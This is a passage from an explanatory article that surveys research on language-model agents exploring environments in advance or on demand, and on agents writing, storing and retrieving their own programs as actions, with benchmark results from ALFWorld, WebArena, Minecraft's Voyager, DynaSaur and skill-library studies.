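Ye and colleagues then altered the ALFWorld households. They moved objects, such as from a kitchen counter to a bedroom drawer. They changed what the agent had to do before an action would work, such as opening a container that was normally open. They also added similar objects, such as extra books when the task required a particular one. The task-trained model did much worse in these households. The model trained on both tasks and exploration declined less, and when it explored first, it had the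 highest success rate and the smallest drop. This is the study's best evidence for exploring in advance, because the agent's old habits were wrong and exploration could correct them.

### Who writes the checkpoints?

A program extracts the checkpoints from the game's internal records, much as Jericho uses the object tree to find valid actions. It then removes the ones it classifies as irrelevant. The reward therefore contains information about what matters in the environment, even though the agent has no task. To train an agent this way on an unfamiliar machine, someone would first have to list what the machine can do.

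The agent needs the checkpoints only during training, so in principle it could practise in games and then explore places that have no list of checkpoints. The experiments didn't test this, because they used the same three kinds of environment for training and testing. Coverage also gives every checkpoint equal weight, so in a house with 20 drawers and one stove, opening one more drawer counts as much as discovering how to turn on the stove.

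### Exploring websites and phone apps

Websites have no list of checkpoints, but many people use the same site for many tasks, so exploring it once can help with all of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, had a language model invent ten kinds of visitor for each site. One might be a first-time user of a travel site who wants to know what happens if they search for a flight without choosing a date. An agent played each visitor for up to 30 steps and wrote a rule after every action, such as "clicking 'Go' opens a calendar". Another model removed obvious and repeated rules, and the rest went into the agent's prompt for later tasks.

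They tested GPT-4.1 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website.

| Site | Tasks | Success without rules (%) | Success with rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 187 | 37 | 33 |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31 | 27 |
| GitLab | 180 | 48 | 45 |
| Map | 109 | 28 | 31 |
| Reddit | 106 | 29 | 42 |
| Tasks across several sites | 48 | 2 | 23 |

Chen and colleagues report that overall success rose from 30% to 35%. But weighting each site's figures in the table by its number of tasks gives a rise from 34% to 35%, or about seven tasks out of 812. The rules helped a great deal on Reddit and with tasks that span several sites, but did some harm on the three largest sites. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model can already predict how simple sites work, so the rules only make the prompt longer.

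Exploring one site used about 7 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. On Reddit, the agent then completed about 14 more tasks than it would have without exploring, which works out to about 500,000 tokens per additional success. If a user had only one task there, all 7 million tokens would go towards that task. On GitLab, exploration used as many tokens, and the agent performed worse afterwards.

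The type of site doesn't determine whether exploration helps. In *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026), a program clicked through each site once and saved a map of its pages and menus. The agent completed 58.8% of 165 WebArena tasks with the map and 51.2% without it. The map raised success on GitLab from 53.1% to 65.5% but made no difference on Reddit, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result. The WebChallenger agent already completed 71.4% of the Reddit tasks without a map, so it may have had less to learn there. On WebArena's online-map site, success fell slightly with the saved map, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

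In *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what an agent explores turns out to be useful. Their program explored six phone apps by trying untested actions on a screen, going back after each one and checking that it had returned to the same place. It saved 1,168 screens, each with a description and a route to it. The researchers then tested agents on 84 tasks that required reaching a particular screen, such as the one for creating an alarm.

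The saved screens included the right one for only 55 of the 84 tasks. In the Amazon app, the program saved 287 screens but covered 8 of 17 tasks. Exploration thus produced many screens that were not the target of any task, though some were useful as steps along a route.

With this memory, the model Qwen-VL-Max reached the right screen in 71.4% of tasks, up from 59.5%, and UI-TARS in 58.3%, up from 52.4%. These gains of ten and five tasks could each be due to chance. Random exploration gave UI-TARS a larger gain, of ten tasks. Better routes seemed to matter more than better choices of screen. Replacing the automatic routes for Qwen-VL-Max with ones made by people raised success to 79.8%, but replacing the chosen screens instead left it at about 70%.

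### Exploring first or on demand

An agent that waits for its task can limit its search to what the task requires. OPINE-World, for example, focuses its trials on effects that its program cannot yet explain. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that most real environments are too large to explore fully in advance, and suggest using the task to guide exploration as a next step.

To explore on demand, however, an agent has to judge when it knows too little. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) shows that this is difficult for a language model without help. In the paper's simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess at once or check boxes first, but each check reduces the prize's value. If one box has a 70% chance of containing the prize and the other two have 15% each, guessing the likeliest box earns 0.7 of the prize's original value on average. When each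 check multiplies the value by 0.6, the agent should guess at once, because it could earn at most 0.6 after checking. When each check multiplies the value by 0.9, the agent should check first, because checking until it knows the answer earns 0.87 on average.

A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best strategy in 23% of cases when it played without the probabilities and in 94% when the prompt included them. It could do the reasoning but lacked an estimate of its uncertainty.

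In a more realistic test, the model had to write code to read a data file whose filename only hinted at its format. It could check details of the format first or run the code and see whether it worked. Without estimates from a separate program, it always checked something first, even when the penalty for running the code was small, and reinforcement learning didn't change this. With the estimates, it varied its approach according to the penalties. The gain in reward was small, from 0.259 to 0.268 after training.

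The task-trained agents in Ye and colleagues' study explored too little, while Ding and colleagues' agent often checked too much. Rewarding an agent for completing tasks can therefore leave it with a fixed habit of doing either. A fixed exploration stage has the same weakness, because the agent goes through it even when the environment is ordinary.

Exploring in advance can reduce the risk of unwanted actions. An agent that tries unfamiliar buttons may buy something in a shopping app or send something in a messaging app. Orsini and colleagues limited this risk by using test devices and disposable accounts, whereas an agent that explores in the middle of a task usually does so on the user's own account. However, the saved screens and routes are meant only for the app version and account state in which they were recorded. Orsini and colleagues advise users to explore again under their own accounts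 when the account's state matters, which brings back some of the risk.

Exploring in advance therefore makes the most sense when many tasks share a stable environment that works in unexpected ways. Saving tokens on each task is a weaker reason to explore. Hwang and colleagues' map saved only about 7,000 tokens per task, so an exploration that used 7 million tokens would have to serve about 1,000 tasks to save as many as it used. It could be worthwhile sooner if it also raised the success rate.

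### Finding the evidence but missing the explanation

An agent can find a lot and still misunderstand what it has found. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a world with five areas, each with its own objects and instruments. At the start, the agent learns a theory that every object works independently at its own rate. This fits the first examples perfectly but is wrong in general, because several objects can share one hidden worker that serves them in turn. At the end of each cycle, maintenance assigns all 36 objects to nine workers, so most of the objects fall silent.

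The agent has 200 actions to find out why the work keeps stopping. Unlike Ye and colleagues' explorers, it knows this general aim from the start, but it doesn't learn which change's effects it must predict until it has ten actions left. It then has to give three exact instrument readings.

The world contains 18 findings, each made up of evidence and a conclusion. In the hardest version, 11 models gathered the evidence for an average of 5.0 findings but drew the right conclusion for only 2.9. They often rejected the theory they had been taught, but none suggested that there were hidden workers. A shortage of actions can't be the main reason, because a prepared script collected all the readings needed for the prediction in 39 actions.

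Li and colleagues also tested a version that described the hidden law in general terms. When the evidence remained scattered, the models ran 14.8 experiments with this description and 5.0 without it. But across the versions, the description added only about one finding, so it didn't make the models much better at putting the results together.

On the same set of worlds, the newer models did better: Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.6 findings and GPT-6 Astra 7.1, compared with 3.5 for the other models, although the newer models also used their developers' own harnesses. No model made an exact prediction within 200 actions. With 600 actions, Claude Fable 5.1 made one, in a version that described the law and placed related evidence side by side.

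A coverage score would not detect this difficulty, because an agent could visit all five areas and operate every object while still believing that each object works independently. In ALFWorld, by contrast, objects mostly behave as their names suggest, so a list of what the agent found and which actions worked is close to a full explanation of how the environment works.

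## Agents that write their own actions as programs

An agent that can write programs can add its own actions to the commands and buttons already available in an environment such as a kitchen or a website. In a game, one program might make the player walk to a tree, chop it until they have four logs and turn the logs into planks. The agent can later run the whole program as a single action. Nobody can list all the actions available to such an agent, because a program can be any length.

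### Counting short programs

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, built simple programs for a maze. Each program is a series of five moves left, right, up or down, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. Each additional move multiplies that number by four, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 programs of ten moves. Zork's action templates and vocabulary limit the candidate commands to 115 million, but the number of possible programs has no such limit.

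Most of these programs are useless because they duplicate shorter or more direct ones. In a large open room, "left, right, left, right, left" has the same result as "left". The 1,024 five-move programs lead to only 36 different cells, and the million ten-move programs to only 121.

Most candidate programs in an ordinary programming language don't run. The 95 printable characters can form 95¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, strings of ten characters, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Language models avoid most of the gibberish because they have learned from code that people wrote, much as CALM learned plausible commands from transcripts of text games.

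A program can make later searches much shorter, although it can't make the agent's basic commands do anything new. Suppose an agent has four basic moves, and reaching a goal takes the same five moves done twice. An agent that searches move by move has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to consider. If it has stored the five moves as a program, it can choose among five actions and needs only two of them, which leaves 5² = 25 sequences. A program can also contain conditions, such as "keep walking until you reach a wall", so it can work in corridors of different lengths.

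### Voyager learns to craft

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, gave an agent this ability in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, and had no goal except to discover as many different things as possible. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the player's surroundings, possessions and earlier successes and failures.
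2. The harness retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the task. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call the stored ones.
3. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages, along with feedback from the game, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the player has completed the task. If not, it suggests a correction, and GPT-4 rewrites the program.
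5. If the task is complete, the harness stores the program with a description. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe. Minecraft has acacia wood but no acacia axe, so the program stopped with an error, and GPT-4 changed it to make a wooden axe from the same wood.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the competing agents. It needed an average of 6 rounds to make its first wooden tool, while AutoGPT, the only competitor that made one, needed 92. When the researchers replaced the proposed tasks with random ones, Voyager found 93% fewer items, because many tasks were too hard to attempt so early. When they removed the check on whether a task was complete, it found 73% fewer.

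To test the library of stored programs, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library, and its average for each task was between 18 and 21 rounds. Without the library it succeeded in 11 attempts and averaged 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mainly saved time. The new world had a different landscape but the same rules, so the test doesn't show whether the programs would help in another game.

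Voyager also depended on GPT-4's existing knowledge of Minecraft, which was sometimes wrong. For example, GPT-4 proposed crafting a "copper sword", which didn't exist in the game, and used cobblestone as fuel. The agent didn't have to learn how to move or mine, because its programs could call ready-made functions for such actions.

### DynaSaur writes the functions it lacks

In *DynaSaur*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GAIA, a set of questions that may require searching the web, reading files or doing calculations. Their agent starts with human-made tools, including a web browser and a file reader. Each action is a piece of Python code that can use these tools or, if they are not enough, define a new function. The harness stores new functions for later questions.

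The table shows the percentage of correct answers from agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| What the agent could use | All questions (%) | Hardest questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made tools | 35.2 | 11.5 |
| Human-made tools and new functions | 38.8 | 15.4 |
| Human-made tools, new functions and stored functions | 41.8 | 26.9 |
| New functions only | 21.8 | 7.7 |
| New and stored functions | 23.0 | 7.7 |

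This test had 165 questions, so writing new functions added six correct answers, and storing functions added five more. Either gain could be due to chance. The human-made tools helped far more than the agent's own functions did.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at 22 questions that the full agent answered correctly and the agent with only human-made tools got wrong. In 13 of them, the weaker agent failed because it lacked a suitable tool, and the full agent had written one. But the full agent answered only 11 more questions correctly overall, so it must have got about 11 wrong that the weaker agent got right.

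### What agents build in 2026

Agents now commonly write their own tools. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote route-finding programs for a maze game in ARC-AGI-3. In *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models could control a computer only by typing commands into a terminal, and they had a file system where they could save notes and programs. Leading models wrote their own tools in the file system and reused them later in the same task. On 105 desktop tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 27.6% with the file system and 15.5% without it. Because the file system also held the model's notes, this difference doesn't measure the value of the programs alone.

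Stored programs reduce work the most when a task repeats the same steps. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents 126 tasks of this kind, such as compiling an encyclopedia of several dog breeds. An agent can work out how to collect the information for one breed, save the steps as a program and run it for the others. When GPT-5.2 had this option, its success rate rose only slightly, from 87% to 90%, but it used 79% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed both with and without the option.

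Letting programs call other stored programs, as Voyager's did, lowered GPT-5.2's success rate to 79%. In one failure, a simple program returned a blank for the temperament of a rare breed. The program that used this result crashed when it tried to split the blank into words, and the program for the whole encyclopedia then failed too.

Programs written by people still seem to be better on average than those written by agents. *SkillsBench* tests agents that use skills, which are stored instructions and code. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that its agent scored 59.7% on this benchmark with human-written skills and 53.4% with skills it had created itself.

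### A program that runs can still be wrong

In a text game, a valid action only has to be accepted by the game and change something. A program worth storing also has to do what the agent intended, and do it again with other inputs or in other places. Running a program once shows whether it executes, but finding out whether it had the intended effect requires checking the result, and that check can be wrong. Voyager, for example, sometimes killed a spider and collected its string without recognising this as success.

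One successful run is weak evidence that a program will work in other cases. For example, an agent that needs a program to give the day of the week for any date might write one that always returns "Tuesday". If the agent tests it with a date that falls on a Tuesday, the program will run without errors and give the right answer.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested how often agents store faulty tools. Their agents worked through series of 11 tasks. Some tasks required an ability the agents lacked, such as decoding an unfamiliar file format, and later tasks let them reuse the tools they had written. The researchers then ran 222 tools written by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, each on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had never seen. Of these tools, 215 (96.8%) gave no correct answers.

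Tools that the researchers wrote by hand passed all the hidden tests, so the tests were possible to pass. One of Haiku's tools, which checked whether records followed a set of rules, also gave the right answer every time. On inputs designed to cause trouble, the faulty tools ran without crashing about half the time, so an agent would often have received a wrong answer with no error message.

Many of these tools were probably wrong from the start, since the agents completed only about a third of their tasks. The clearest case of a tool that worked only where its author had tested it comes from a separate trial, in which an agent using a Claude Sonnet model completed 95% of the tasks in one series while relying on a decoder that failed every hidden test.

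Reused programs worked much better in Chen and colleagues' study than in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's. When Gemini 3 Pro received programs saved from easy tasks, it completed 19 of 21 hard tasks, up from 16 without them. But the hard tasks were longer versions of the easy ones, and the programs combined reliable existing tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's agents often had to write the whole procedure themselves, and the hidden inputs covered cases that the original task didn't include. Results also depend on which model writes the programs. Programs written by Claude saved tokens for all four models that used them, while those written by MiniMax sometimes increased token use.

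A harness can test whether a program is reusable before storing it. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about pictures that rewrites some of its older programs to use a new function. It accepts the function only after running the rewritten programs and checking their answers. This test rejects functions that work on only one problem, but it can't guarantee that the functions it accepts will work on problems unlike the old ones.

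### Ranking an action that the agent has never used

An agent with many stored programs needs a way to judge which ones might help before running them. DynaSaur uses descriptions. The agent writes one line about the purpose of each new function, and a language model turns the line into a vector. When the agent searches for a function, the harness turns its request into a vector too and calculates

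similarity = (request · description) / (|request| × |description|).

If the vectors had only two numbers, a request at (3, 4) and a description at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The agent receives the ten functions with the highest similarity. This works for functions it has never used on this kind of task, but the description records only what a function is meant to do, so a faulty decoder and a working one could have the same description.

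Jain and colleagues instead based the ranking on what an action does. They tested the method on puzzles in which an agent places tools, such as trampolines and fans, to guide a ball to a goal. There are 2,111 tools. For each one, a neural network receives recordings of a test ball hitting it from different directions and at different speeds, and compresses them into a vector. A second network combines this vector with the current state of the puzzle to give the tool a score. The agent then chooses each available tool with probability

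e^(score of the tool) / sum of e^(score) over all available tools.

If three new tools score 2, 1 and 0, the agent chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. It can score a tool it has never placed because the score depends on how the tool behaves rather than on past rewards. During training, the agent received a different random selection of tools in each attempt, which kept it from relying on the same few tools.

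In one puzzle, agents that learned from scratch with a new set of tools needed about 3 million steps to match this agent's immediate performance with them. An agent trained on other tools by an ordinary method and then retrained on the new set needed over a million.

The results were worse when the new tools were of a completely different kind, such as fans and conveyor belts for an agent trained with trampolines and cannons. The agent sometimes misjudged which way a conveyor belt would move the ball. It also didn't collect the recordings itself, so the method is a way to rank a new action but not to find out what that action does. An agent could get similar evidence about a program by running it on sample inputs in a sandbox, provided the run has no effects that matter outside the sandbox.

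### When the library gets too large

Storing more programs makes each search harder. If the maze agent stored all 1,024 five-move programs alongside its four moves, there would be 1,028² ≈ 1.06 million ways to choose two actions, slightly more than the number of ten-move sequences it started with. The single stored program helped so much because the agent didn't have to find it among a thousand others.

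Language models have a similar problem. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, gives these figures from one controlled test:

| Skills in the library | Correct skill chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| 16–32 | 96–98 |
| 64 | 92 |
| 128 | 78 |
| 256 | 64 |

Similar skills cause much of the difficulty. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills. When the 20 were ten pairs of similar skills, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. An agent that writes a slightly different program for every new task will fill its library with similar skills.

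An agent may also fail to use the library at all. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that performance fell most when the library grew from one skill to ten, mostly because the models didn't call any skill. Growing it from ten to thirty made little further difference. Models vary greatly in how many irrelevant skills they can handle. *SkillCoach* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash began to choose skills noticeably worse with about 26 irrelevant ones, while the most robust models did so only at about 194.

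Better search helps an agent find the right skill in a large library. In *SkillZip* (2026), as the library grew from 200 to 100,000 skills, the share of searches in which an existing method ranked the right skill first fell from 72.1% to 41.8%. The paper's own method, which searches sections of skills as well as whole ones, fell from 78.3% to 65.1%. Another remedy is to keep the library small. The agent in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) regularly merges similar tools and removes others. Removal is risky because a program unused for months may be the only one that solves a rare problem.

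### A game that creates actions on request

Minecraft's rules determine what is possible before Voyager writes its first program. In the text adventures of *STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues, 2025), however, the set of valid actions can grow during play. A language model first writes a story and the code for every action in it. If a player then types an action the story didn't include, the model writes code for that too.

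If a player types "break bucket", the model generates the action's requirements and effects. Breaking the bucket might require a hammer, and if the game has no hammer, the software creates one and puts it in a random room. The bucket also needs a new property, "broken". The software then checks the other actions that involve the bucket, and may change "fill bucket with water" so that it no longer works once the bucket is broken.

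The player can't break the bucket until they find the hammer, so requests don't succeed automatically. New actions must also involve at least one thing that already exists in the game. Some may require another new action first, but the researchers limited this to one step to prevent an endless chain.

Zhou and colleagues tested 90 new actions, three for each of 30 objects and characters. For about 80% of them, the code worked in the game and had requirements the player could meet. Only about 60% also had the effects a person would expect, judging by the researchers' own reading of the code. For example, code for "drop the bag" would be wrong if it marked the bag as dropped but left it in the player's possession, because the bag would then follow the player from room to room. "Illuminate the forest with the flashlight" was hard to implement because rooms in these games can't have properties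 such as being lit.

A player of such a game can't finish discovering which actions are possible, because asking for an action can make it possible. In the model by Halpern and colleagues, an agent searches for a fixed number of hidden actions, and exploring leaves the environment unchanged. In the game, an attempt can add a hammer, a property and several new actions, and can also remove old ones. The player may also become unable to finish the story, for example by breaking the only bucket when the ending requires a bucket of water.
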